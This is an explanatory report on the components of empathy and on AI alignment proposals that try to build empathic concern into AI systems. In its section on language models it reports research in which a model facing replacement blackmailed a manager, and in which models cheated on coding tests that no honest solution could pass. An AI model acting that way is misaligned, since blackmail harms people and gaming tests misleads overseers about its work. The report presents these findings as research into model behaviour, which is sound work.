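# Components of Empathy and Which Ones AI Alignment Proposals Aim to Reproduce

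## What the parts of empathy are, and why AI safety researchers want them

In everyday use, empathy means responding to what another person thinks or feels. Psychologists use the word for several processes, including coming to share someone's mood, working out what they are thinking, and wanting them to be all right. A person can do one of these without the others, so when researchers propose to give an artificial intelligence (AI) system "empathy", it matters which process they mean. Several such proposals come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want.

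Suppose a woman gets an emailed notice, with her name and an old address on it, that she owes 1,840 euros and that bailiffs will come on Friday unless she pays tonight. Someone made up the debt to scare people into paying. She pastes the notice into a chat with an AI assistant and types, in capitals, that she can't breathe and doesn't know what to do.

Suppose the assistant becomes agitated too, which psychologists call emotional contagion. It starts using short, urgent sentences, repeats the deadline, and tells her to hurry, though neither of them has checked whether the notice is genuine.

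A different assistant correctly infers that she is afraid, believes the debt is real, and would pay a good deal right now just to make the fear stop. The fraudster was counting on this state of mind, and a lender with a bad loan to sell would like to know about it. This inference is perspective-taking, and it does not by itself determine how the assistant will use what it has inferred.

A third assistant aims to get her out of trouble. It tells her not to pay yet, asks who the creditor is supposed to be, and gets her to ring that company on the number from an old bill. This is empathic concern, and it conflicts with what she most wants at that moment, which is the relief that paying would bring.

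### Working definitions

| | Input | Process | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | Signs of another's emotional state: a face, a voice, frightened wording | Matching, with no need to know why the state is there or whose it is | A similar state in the observer |
| Perspective-taking (also "cognitive empathy" or "theory of mind") | What the other does and tells, plus general knowledge of people | Inference | A belief about what the other thinks, wants or feels |
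| Empathic concern (close to "sympathy" and "compassion") | A perception that the other is in need | Valuing the other's welfare | A goal: that the other be better off |
| Personal distress | Another's suffering | Discomfort of one's own at the sight of it | A goal: one's own relief |

The table includes personal distress because people easily mistake it for concern. A human clerk in the assistant's place who cannot bear the woman's crying could end the discomfort by helping her with the notice or by sending her to another desk. If the clerk is concerned about her, sending her away solves nothing. In *These Things Called Empathy*, the psychologist Daniel Batson (2009) distinguishes these states by preposition: one can feel distressed *by* another's state (personal distress), *as* the other does (contagion), or *for* the other (concern).

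Concern does not require sharing the other person's feelings. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson gives the example of an unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings to share but for whom a bystander can still feel concern. Concern does require some belief about how the other person is doing, and that belief may be false. An assistant that believed the debt notice was genuine could, with good intentions, help the woman pay it.

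In both contagion and personal distress, the self-other distinction is missing or blurred, meaning that a person loses track of which states are their own and which are another's. Neuroscientists often reserve the word "empathy" for cases where the distinction holds. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) uses a definition with four conditions: a person has a feeling, the feeling resembles another's, it arose from observing or imagining the other, and the person knows that the other is its source. If only the last condition is missing, the state is contagion. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* (Decety and Moriguchi, 2007) makes nearly the same distinction, describing contagion as sharing an emotion without self-awareness. In Singer's account of personal distress, the shared feeling grows so strong that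 the boundary between self and other blurs, the other's suffering becomes the person's own burden, and the person usually wants to get away.

### How psychology came to separate them

In 1759, Adam Smith distinguished quick, involuntary sympathy from an intellectual grasp of what someone feels. Questionnaires of the 1960s and 1970s nonetheless tended to combine these into a single empathy score. Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, objected that a single score hides which quality is affecting behaviour. One of his examples was a widely used test in which children look at pictures of another child in various situations and report how they themselves feel. A low score could mean either that a child misread the picture or that the child read it well and had no reaction.

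Davis collected more than fifty statements and had 452 people rate how well each one described them. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements the same people tend to endorse, and found four groups. He found the same four with a revised set of statements and another 427 people, although this time he had specified four in advance. The final questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, has seven items for each group: perspective-taking, empathic concern, personal distress, and fantasy, which is the tendency to identify with characters in books and films. People high in empathic concern tend to agree with "I would describe myself as a pretty soft-hearted person", and people high in personal distress with "I tend to lose control during emergencies".

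The questionnaire has weaknesses that matter for anyone who borrows its categories. *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* (Batchelder, Brosnan and Ashwin, 2017) cites later analyses in which the four-group structure fitted the data poorly. It also notes that items with wording such as "I try to" measure whether people make an effort to see another's side, not whether they see it accurately. None of the four scales covers contagion, which a questionnaire could hardly measure because people often catch a mood without noticing.

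Batson went at the problem by sorting the uses of the word. He imagines lunch with a friend who has just learned that she is losing her job. Over that lunch one might:

- know what she is thinking and feeling
- copy her posture, or match her neural responses
- come to feel as she feels
- project oneself into her situation
- imagine how she is thinking and feeling
- imagine how one would think and feel in her place
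- feel uneasy at seeing her so upset
- feel sorry for her

Researchers have called every one of these empathy. Batson thinks the confusion arises because people use the word to answer two questions at once: how people know what others think and feel, and what leads them to respond with care. The first question is about knowing the friend's state, and the next five items on the list are rival explanations of how people come to know it. Unease and sorrow are reactions to that knowledge, so they belong with the question about care.

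Batson also denies that the eight states are components of a single thing. In Decety and Moriguchi's model, by contrast, affective sharing, self-awareness, mental flexibility and emotion regulation interact to produce one experience, and none of them accounts for it alone. Batson's view is the safer assumption for someone building a machine, because if the states are separate, reproducing one gives no reason to expect the others.

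Usage has not settled since. *Neuronal Correlates of Empathy* cites a review by Hall and Schwartz of 489 studies, which used 72 different instruments. The most common, Davis's, appeared in only 36% of the studies. Researchers now usually divide empathy roughly into three parts, though, including when they write about AI. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) distinguishes cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy, and *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same three.

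The term "affective empathy" needs particular care because researchers use it in different senses. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (Niazi, 2026) uses it for the automatic sharing of another's emotional state, which is roughly contagion. Batchelder and colleagues use it for both sharing a feeling and reacting to it appropriately, and they group Davis's concern and distress scales under it. A person who scores high on "affective empathy" might therefore catch other people's panic, want to help, or become very distressed. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) adds a sense from AI research, in which a simulated agent has "affective empathy" when its own internal need depends partly on another agent's need. A claim that an AI system has affective empathy is therefore not very informative unless its author explains which sense is meant.

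### What alignment researchers hope for

A rule covers the cases its writer thought of. A developer could forbid an assistant to recommend paying any unverified debt, which would protect the woman with the notice but not the next person, who has a fake job offer. A system that wanted people to be out of trouble would have a reason to help both, even when nobody was checking, so it would need fewer rules and less supervision. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) expresses a stronger hope, that an empathic AI might stay receptive to human values even if humans could no longer completely control it. He adds that empathy is not a complete solution, since most humans have it and human history is still full of wars. The hope depends on empathic concern in particular. An assistant that only shares the woman's panic, or only recognizes it accurately,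 needs as much supervision as before and possibly more.

### The machine-learning terms

The proposals come from machine learning, so this report uses a few of its terms. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants are language models with further training.

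Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. They change with every sentence, while in ordinary use the weights stay the same between conversations. The woman's message in capitals and a calm question about the same notice would produce different activations, which researchers can compare number by number. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose.

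In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. More exactly, it learns to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one time step and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward function is the rule that assigns these rewards. When nobody can score every situation directly, developers can train a second predictor, called a learned reward model, to estimate how much reward a situation will bring.

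Steven Byrnes's essay *Social drives 1* (2025) treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, in which reward is a signal in the brain. Cheese is therefore not itself a reward for a mouse, but eating it will probably trigger one if the mouse is hungry. Byrnes distinguishes reward from desire, which he describes as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself.

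The difference between the two matters in training. Suppose a developer rewards the assistant whenever a user's next message is calmer than the last. The woman will write more calmly once she learns that the notice is a fraud, but also once she has paid. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favour the one in which she keeps her money.

### Four families of proposal

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues fine-tune a language model to reduce deception. Their method, self-other overlap training, moves the model's activations for a prompt about itself closer to its activations for a matching prompt about someone else. Researchers working on modelled social instincts, mostly Byrnes, try to reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social life, such as one that makes a friend's apparent happiness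 rewarding. They hope AI designers can use what they find. In a third approach, the designer writes another agent's welfare directly into what the system optimises. Yoshida and Man do this with simulated bodily needs, and Albarracin and colleagues do it with an adjustable weight on a partner's payoff. Developers of chat assistants take a fourth approach, fine-tuning language models on the judgments of human or AI evaluators so that the replies show more care.

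None of these proposals depends on whether the system feels anything. Each component has a function that can be described, and one can check whether a system performs it. Albarracin and colleagues define empathic concern as the weight a system gives to another agent's outcomes when it plans, and they state that they do not model the sharing of emotion. *SENSE-7* (2025), a scheme for rating how empathetic chatbots seem to their users, also leaves feeling aside, but it treats empathy as an outward display, in replies that come across as supportive, caring and helpful.

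These two descriptions don't always fit the same system, because a system can produce kind words without pursuing anything on the user's behalf. Changing the situation can show which one applies. For example, the woman could send the same notice with a calm, tidy message saying that she plans to pay it tonight and would like help with the bank transfer. If the system has only learned to comfort people in distress, nothing in her message would prompt that response, whereas a system that has her welfare as a goal would still have a reason to warn her about the fraud.

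## Emotional contagion: taking on another's state

Contagion requires less of the observer than anything else people call empathy, and researchers have found it in rodents as well as people.

### How a state spreads

The psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson set out the best-known account of the mechanism in 1993. In their account, an observer sees a frown or hears a tense voice and automatically copies it. Because frowning makes a person feel slightly worse and smiling slightly better, the two people end up in similar moods. Hatfield and her colleagues also found that what people say about their feelings strongly influences what listeners believe they feel, but listeners' own moods depend more on nonverbal cues. A person might therefore believe a sad friend who says "I'm fine" and still come away feeling low.

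Copying facial expressions can't fully explain emotional contagion if moods also spread by email, but evidence from text is hard to interpret. In 2014, Kramer and colleagues reduced the number of negative posts in some Facebook users' feeds, and those users then wrote about 0.07% fewer negative words. The effect was small, and a word count can't show whether anyone's mood changed or whether people just matched the tone of what they had been reading. For the same reason, when a language model matches the tone of its input, that doesn't show whether its own state has changed.

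Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal proposed that perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representation of that state, which is enough to start a matching response even without visible copying. They made this mechanism the core of a larger model, in which empathy is layered like a Russian doll. Contagion is the innermost doll, sympathetic concern and consolation form around it, and perspective-taking and targeted helping form the outermost layer. Each layer depends on the ones inside it.

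If that were right, engineers would have to build contagion into a machine before they could give it concern. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) accept that contagion has a basic perception-action mechanism but reject the strict order. Their counterexample is people with psychopathy or narcissistic personality disorder, who can be very good at perspective-taking. Batson's example of an unconscious accident victim is also a problem for the model, because the victim has no feeling to catch.

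In the strong version of the mirror-neuron theory, mirroring is the basis of empathy in general. Mirror neurons are cells that Vittorio Gallese and colleagues at the University of Parma found in the premotor cortex of macaques. They fire both when the monkey makes a goal-directed hand movement and when it watches another individual make one. Gallese holds that people understand others' emotions in a similar way, by simulating their bodily states.

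Mirror neurons respond to hand actions in monkeys, but the human evidence doesn't show that they account for empathy with a person's grief. According to the studies that Newen and colleagues review, mirror-neuron processes are heavily involved in contagion, but registering someone's pain and starting to help seems to rely mainly on other regions, the anterior insula and rostral cingulate cortex. Sympathy for a feeling one doesn't share relies on the perspective-taking network. Newen and colleagues conclude that empathy has no single neural correlate.

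*Graded Empathy* (Levy and Bader, 2020) also takes a philosophical objection from the phenomenological tradition. Someone who passes a stranger with a bent posture and a sad, reddish face grasps at once that the stranger is sad, without imitating anything. People therefore don't seem to need mirroring to recognise a feeling, though it may well explain how they catch one.

### What contagion motivates

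An observer who catches someone else's bad feeling wants to end their own discomfort. Helping can do this by making the sufferer less upset. Leaving, looking away or getting the sufferer to keep quiet can do it by reducing how much of the sufferer's distress gets through. The caught feeling gives the observer no reason to prefer one method over another, so they will tend to use whichever is easiest. This is how contagion turns into personal distress, and why Batson's later experiments varied how easily people could leave.

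Strong emotional contagion can also stop the observer from doing anything, including helping. Rodents that watch another animal receive foot shocks often freeze too, and *Pro-social preference in an automated operant two-choice reward task* notes that the freezing seems to be stronger in observers that have been shocked themselves.

The easiest way to relieve one's own distress sometimes also helps another. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* describes rats that had learned to press a lever for food but refrained when pressing it also shocked a rat next to them. They may have stopped out of consideration for their neighbour, but they would also have stopped if they only found its reaction unpleasant.

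### The trapped-rat experiments

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate shut in a tube, whose door the free rat could tip open from outside. They repeated this daily for twelve days, with no training and no food reward. If the free rat hadn't opened the door after a set time, the researchers opened it halfway and didn't count that session as a success.

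The rats took about seven days on average to learn to open the door. By the end, 23 of 30 opened it reliably, usually within minutes. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control groups, where the tube was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty while the cagemate was loose behind a perforated screen.

The researchers then tried to rule out simpler explanations. Nine rats kept freeing a cagemate even when it could only exit into a separate arena, and they eventually stopped opening the tube when it was empty. When a second tube held five chocolate chips, rats opened both tubes about equally fast and shared the chocolate in 52% of trials.

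In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) used midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, to test whether a free rat has to be upset to help a trapped cagemate. They used 16 rats per group for the trapped cagemate and 8 per group for chocolate. The table gives the average number of sessions, out of twelve, in which a rat opened the door.

| Injection | Cagemate in the tube | Chocolate in the tube |
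|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | not tested |
| Saline | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats on the high dose could still work the door, because they opened it for chocolate, but they mostly didn't open it for a cagemate. Nadolol, a drug that blocks some of the body's stress reactions without entering the brain, left helping at about the saline level (4.3), so midazolam's effect probably comes from the brain.

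This is the best evidence from the rat work that affect helps cause helping, but it has gaps. The low dose barely changed the average number of openings compared with saline. The chocolate test rules out sedation, but not the possibility that midazolam makes company less attractive. The researchers themselves note that drugs of this type can reduce oxytocin transmission, which matters for social behaviour.

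More distress didn't mean more helping, either. In a separate experiment, the researchers taped the door shut and made 20 free rats watch a trapped cagemate for 40 minutes. The rats whose stress hormone rose most were the slowest to open the door over the next twelve days, and the hormone response accounted for about half the variation in speed (r² = 0.52). Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues infer an inverted U, in which moderate arousal is best for helping, and they connect the high end with personal distress in humans. That is plausible, but they inferred the low end of the curve from a drug experiment and the high end from this one, and within this experiment alone the calmest rats helped most.

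Helping also depended on the trapped rat's strain. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, a 2014 paper from the same group, more than two-thirds of rats learned to free a rat of a familiar strain, but only 5 of 24 learned to free a rat of an unfamiliar strain. The trapped rats made similar numbers of alarm calls in both cases. Either the free rats caught less distress from rats of an unfamiliar strain, or they caught it but were less motivated to help.

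Other researchers doubt that rats open the door out of empathy. Some argue that they do it for company. The separate-arena test counts against this, as does an experiment by Sato and colleagues in which rats let a cagemate out of a pool of water but left the door shut when the pool was dry. Habit is harder to rule out. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, describes rats that had freed cagemates and then went on opening empty tubes just as often, the opposite of the 2011 result. But Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, taught the rats to open the door beforehand and still found that they opened it more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube. The title of *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* (2019) attributes the behaviour in mice to interest in the restraint tool.

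Even if the sceptics are wrong and the trapped rat's distress does cause the free rat to open the door, the free rat may be acting to relieve its own distress. It had no way out of the arena, and although it could have kept to the walls instead of going to the tube, only opening the door would end the distress for both animals. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concede this when they write that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Later work has the same problem. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, counts 37 studies that used helping tasks, all of which involved something unpleasant such as restraint, water or shocks, so the helper's own relief is always a possible motive.

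### Could a language model catch a mood?

For emotional contagion, an AI system would need an internal state that can shift towards another's in response to it, and that state would have to affect what the system does. A simulated agent whose need depends on its partner's has such a state by design. In a language model, researchers have to look for one and rule out that the model is only continuing a text in its opening tone.

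In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire for humans. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", and scores run from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which would count as little or no anxiety in a person. The average rose to 67.8 when each item came with a first-person account of a trauma of about 300 words, and an account of military trauma produced 77.2. Adding a relaxation exercise after the trauma text lowered the average to 44.4. Neutral texts about two-chamber legislatures and from a vacuum cleaner manual had much weaker effects.

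So the emotional content mattered, but the questionnaire scores are very weak evidence of contagion. A program that continues text would produce the same scores without any state of its own. The prompt describes a terrible experience in the first person, then presents "I am tense" to be rated from "not at all" to "very much so", and a high rating is the likely continuation. The researchers also sent each item as a separate request with the trauma text attached again, so the experiment couldn't show whether any effect would last without the text. They call "anxiety" a metaphor here, and they didn't measure any later behaviour, although they cite earlier work by Coda-Forno and colleagues in which anxiety-inducing prompts made language models more biased.

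Looking inside the network is a better approach. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded the activations, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can measure how strongly a vector is active at any word. They can also steer the model by adding the vector to its activations as it runs.

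Steering changed much more than tone. In one test, an earlier version of the model acted as a company's email assistant and found out that another system was about to replace it and that the manager in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised that to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. The researchers also set coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time when it was strongly boosted. In one of the boosted runs, the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its prose, which is hard to describe as a change in text style.

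In these experiments, though, the researchers induced the desperation directly. In contagion, the model would have to pick it up from someone else, and most of the evidence here is against this. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, increasing the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active. A model that had caught the user's mood would have been cheerful. In another conversation, the "calm" vector was inactive during a user's frantic, excited message and active during the reply.

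Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the model represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along nearly perpendicular directions. This is a kind of self-other distinction, which contagion lacks, although "self" here means the current speaker. The same directions also represented the speakers' emotions in dialogues between two invented people.

One transcript from the blackmail tests comes closer to contagion. The "desperate" vector became much more active as the model read an email in which the manager begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. It rose again when the model considered its own position, with minutes left before the manager restricted its access, and decided to threaten him. The assistant's own situation was desperate enough to explain the second rise without contagion, since the vector tracks whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand.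 The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character and didn't find convincing evidence of one, though they think the model can recover the emotion from earlier text when needed.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises a more general objection to treating steering results as evidence of emotions. A model uses its representations of emotion concepts to predict text, so changing them should change what it writes. To show that an emotion is the system's own, one would need to find a structure that changes with the system's own history and circumstances. Claude shows hints of this. Its representation of "desperate" became more active as tests kept failing and when the model detected how much of its token budget (its allowance of text) it had used. But a model writing about a fictional programmer in the same situation might well show the same pattern.

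For safety, whether a user can trigger the emotion matters more than whose emotion it is. One test would have a user describe a personal crisis, in desperate words in half the runs and calm words in the rest, and then ask for help with one of the impossible coding tasks. If the desperate wording increased both the activation of the "desperate" vector during the coding and the rate of cheating, that would be good evidence of contagion in the functional sense. It would also mean that the model does less trustworthy work for people who are panicking.

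## Perspective-taking: predicting what another thinks and feels

Perspective-taking doesn't have to involve sharing the other person's feelings. An assistant could stay calm while predicting that a woman who has received a debt notice will pay tonight unless something changes her mind.

### How the inference might run

The observer starts from what a person does and the situation she is in, and adds anything known about her past. The result is a prediction of what she will do or feel next, or of how she would take some piece of news. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum treat the step in between as planning run backwards. People tend to choose actions that suit their beliefs and desires, so an observer who sees action *a* in situation *s* can use Bayes' rule to estimate the belief *b* and desire *d* behind it:

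P(b, d | a, s) ∝ P(a | b, d, s) × P(b, d | s)

The last term is how plausible the belief and desire were before the person acted. The term before it is how likely someone with that belief and desire is to act this way. The woman is quite likely to ask how to make a bank transfer late at night if she believes the notice, and very unlikely to ask if she thinks it is a fraud, so asking would be good evidence that she believes it.

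Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people predict what someone with a given belief and desire would do. According to theory accounts, people apply general knowledge about minds, such as that frightened people pay to end a threat. According to simulation accounts, people use their own minds as a model. They pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires, use their own decision-making to reach a decision without acting on it, and expect the other person to decide the same way.

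People's mistakes suggest that they both simulate other minds and apply theories about them. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely to expect thirst to bother the hikers more than hunger. An observer's own thirst could easily affect a simulation of the hikers, but it should not affect a theory about them. Rebecca Saxe pointed out in 2005 that other mistakes don't fit simulation. For example, people overestimate how biased others are in their own favour. A simulation would reproduce the observer's actual degree of bias, so the exaggeration probably comes from a cynical theory of human nature. Zaki and Ochsner (2013), in *Neural sources of empathy*, likewise describe several methods, including stereotyping and projecting from oneself.

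An AI system with nothing like human fear could not simulate the woman in this sense, but it could still predict her from general knowledge about frightened people. Neither account requires the observer to want anything for her.

### Beliefs and feelings

*Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking* (Healey and Grossman, 2018) distinguishes inferring what someone believes from inferring what they feel. The standard test of inferring beliefs is the false-belief task. In one version, a boy and a girl have chocolate to share, and the boy hides it in his bag while she is out of sight. Participants first answer a first-order question about where the girl thinks the chocolate is. They then learn that she was watching through the window, and answer a second-order question about where the boy thinks she will look. In tests of inferring feelings, participants may choose which word fits a photograph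 of someone's eyes, or decide what would make a cartoon character feel better.

Inferring thoughts and inferring feelings use some of the same brain regions, including the temporoparietal junction. In the imaging studies that Healey and Grossman review, inferring feelings also tends to involve regions associated with emotion, such as the amygdala. Imaging can't show whether a task needs a particular region, but researchers can test this by interfering with the region's activity. When Kalbe and colleagues used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, healthy men got worse at inferring a cartoon character's thoughts but not his preferences.

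Frontotemporal dementia, which destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, provides similar evidence. Torralva and colleagues gave patients stories in which someone unintentionally commits a social blunder. Patients with mild dementia were better than those with moderate dementia at inferring what the speaker had intended, but no better at inferring how the offended person felt. Patients had apparently lost the ability to infer feelings first. However, many studies use different kinds of questions for thoughts and feelings, which may explain some of the differences.

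Healey and Grossman use "cognitive empathy" only for inferring feelings, while other researchers also use it for inferring beliefs. The same person could therefore be described as having excellent cognitive empathy in one paper and impaired cognitive empathy in another.

### Psychopathic tendencies and autism

The best-known evidence that people can understand others without caring about them comes from psychopathy, and autism is supposed to show the opposite pattern. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared the two in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. One group had psychopathic tendencies, meaning teachers rated them high on both conduct problems and callous, unemotional traits. The other groups had autism, conduct problems without the callous traits, or none of these.

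The boys answered false-belief questions and described short animations of two triangles interacting, for example with one appearing to trick the other. To measure caring, the researchers asked how much the boys would mind various results of their own aggression, including making the victim feel bad. The stories stated what the victim felt, so a boy who was poor at inferring feelings would not lose points for it. In a separate task, the researchers asked how strongly the boys would feel emotions such as fear in various situations.

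| Average score | Psychopathic tendencies (21 boys) | Conduct problems only (23) | Comparison (31) | Autism (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief (maximum 14) | 14.00 | 13.65 | 13.93 | 13.20 |
| Animations, describing intentions (maximum 20) | 12.26 | 13.16 | 13.75 | 11.19 |
| Own fear (maximum 4) | 2.28 | 2.54 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than comparison boys about the victim's feelings when the aggression was a way of getting something. Boys with autism did not differ from comparison boys on this question, but scored lower on both tests of inference. Jones and colleagues call the deficit in boys with psychopathic tendencies one of "affective empathy", although the study's question about victims is closer to empathic concern.

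The evidence that the callous boys cared less is fairly good, though it depends on what boys were willing to say about themselves. The evidence that their perspective-taking was intact is weaker. They all got full marks on the false-belief task, but almost everyone else did too, so the task could not have detected a moderate weakness. On the harder animations, their average was a little closer to that of the boys with autism than to the comparison group's. The difference from the comparison group was not statistically significant, but with 21 boys a real difference could easily go undetected.

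*The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* (2022) found almost no relation between adult prisoners' psychopathy scores and their ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes (r = 0.09). In *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021), Chang, Tillem and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found that psychopathic people consistently do well at inferring beliefs, but that results for feelings are mixed. In one study, psychopathic adults could tell which object a character loved but had trouble judging whether he loved the same object as someone else. In another, callous adolescents were worse at judging what characters felt in a 15-minute film of a dinner party. Chang and colleagues suggest that complexity is the problem, but they also note that the film shows a white, middle-class party, which viewers from other backgrounds may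 find harder to follow.

Questionnaire results are less favourable. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, pooled studies of the general population and found that psychopathic traits were associated with lower self-rated cognitive empathy (r = −0.23) and affective empathy (r = −0.35). Affective empathy here covers both sharing feelings and reacting to them. The results for cognitive empathy varied enormously between studies. Psychopathic people may also score low because they seldom try to take another's perspective, even if they are able to.

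The autism half of this contrast is also less clear. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) finds consistent reports of impaired cognitive empathy but no agreement on emotional empathy, partly because some researchers measure concern, others personal distress, and others a mixture. Not all autistic people have impaired cognitive empathy, either. *Empathic disequilibrium in two different measures of empathy predicts autism traits* (Shalev and Uzefovsky, 2020) cites a study that sorted autistic people into five subgroups by how well they read emotions from eyes, and two of the subgroups did as well as non-autistic people.

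In the general population, cognitive and emotional empathy overlap. Among more than 600 students, Shalev and Uzefovsky found correlations of about 0.4 between self-ratings of the two. But on one of the two questionnaires, about a third of the students had cognitive and emotional scores that differed by at least one standard deviation. Someone who is good at reading people is therefore somewhat more likely than average to respond emotionally to them, but there are many exceptions.

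### What brain injuries separate

If two abilities depend on different brain tissue, an injury should be able to remove either one and leave the other. *Two systems for empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, 2008) reported this pattern, which neurologists call a double dissociation. The study tested 11 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead), 8 with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus (further to the side), 11 with damage outside the frontal lobes, and 34 healthy people.

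The ventromedial patients did worse on second-order false-belief stories and rated themselves low on perspective-taking. The patients with inferior frontal damage showed neither pattern, but they were worse at recognising emotions from the eyes and scored lower on "emotional empathy".

The scores in this study don't support the claim that knowing and caring are separate systems, though many researchers cite it as evidence for that. Its measure of "emotional empathy" was the average of two of Davis's scales, empathic concern and personal distress. On concern alone, the inferior frontal patients averaged 6.3 and the healthy group 6.0. The ventromedial patients, who also had poor perspective-taking, scored lowest on concern, at 2.9. The differences in concern between groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.08). The study therefore separates inferring beliefs from recognising emotions,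 and perhaps from personal distress, but not from concern.

Most brain injuries are less selective. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* (2025) pooled studies comparing patients with uninjured people and found that patients' self-rated cognitive empathy was 0.68 standard deviations lower and their empathic concern 0.38 lower. Psychopathy is better evidence than brain injury that perspective-taking can persist when concern is weak.

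### Able to, but not in the habit

Psychopathic people may also differ from others in when they take someone's perspective. Drayton and colleagues (2018) tested this with prisoners, in an experiment that Chang and colleagues describe. The prisoners saw a picture of a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. They could see every dot, but some were behind the figure. On some trials they had to say how many dots the figure could see, and on others how many they could see themselves.

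Most people are slower to count the dots they can see when an on-screen figure sees a different number, which suggests that they register the figure's view even when it is irrelevant. Prisoners high in psychopathy showed less of this interference, but did as well as other prisoners when asked how many dots the figure could see. Prisoners who showed less interference also tended to have more assault charges.

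The slowing may not measure perspective-taking. Santiesteban and colleagues found in 2014 that people slow down in much the same way when an arrow, which has no perspective to take, points at some of the dots. The prisoners may just have been better at ignoring distractions, which would fit another explanation Chang and colleagues discuss, that psychopathic people have trouble attending to several streams of information at once.

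Meffert and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in the brain. They scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched clips of hands touching affectionately, hurting each other or pushing each other away. According to Medical Xpress (2013), participants first watched the clips as they would a favourite film, then again while trying to feel what the actors felt. The researchers then did similar things to the participants' own hands to find the regions that respond to first-hand experience. On the first viewing, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the others. When the offenders tried to feel with the actors, the difference shrank markedly.

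Chang and colleagues treat this experiment as evidence about inferring feelings, but the offenders were told to share them, so it has at least as much to do with contagion. It complicates the usual picture of psychopathy, because the offenders had some capacity for a vicarious response but seldom used it unprompted. A scan can't show whether the response made them want to help anyone.

The two experiments suggest how a good con artist can also be a careless friend. Deceiving someone gives the con artist a reason to think about what that person believes, but in ordinary life nothing prompts the con artist to do so. Testing an AI system by asking it what a user feels may therefore not show whether it considers the user's feelings when nobody asks.

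### Perspective-taking in negotiations

Negotiators have reason to work out what the other side thinks and feels, but little reason to be kind. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, compared perspective-taking with empathy in three studies. In two of them, pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The seller wanted more than the buyer was allowed to pay, so they could not make a deal on price alone. But the seller would later need a job and the buyer would need someone to run the station, so pairs who discovered this could agree on a lower price plus a job.

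In the first study, people who scored high on Davis's perspective-taking scale were more likely to find the deal, but those who scored high on empathic concern were not. In the second, the researchers told some negotiators to imagine what the other person was thinking and others to imagine what the other person was feeling. A control group focused on their own role. Pairs reached a deal 76% of the time in the thoughts group, 54% in the feelings group, and 39% in the control group. The third study used a job negotiation with several issues, and perspective-takers again did well at both increasing the total gain and claiming a share of it.

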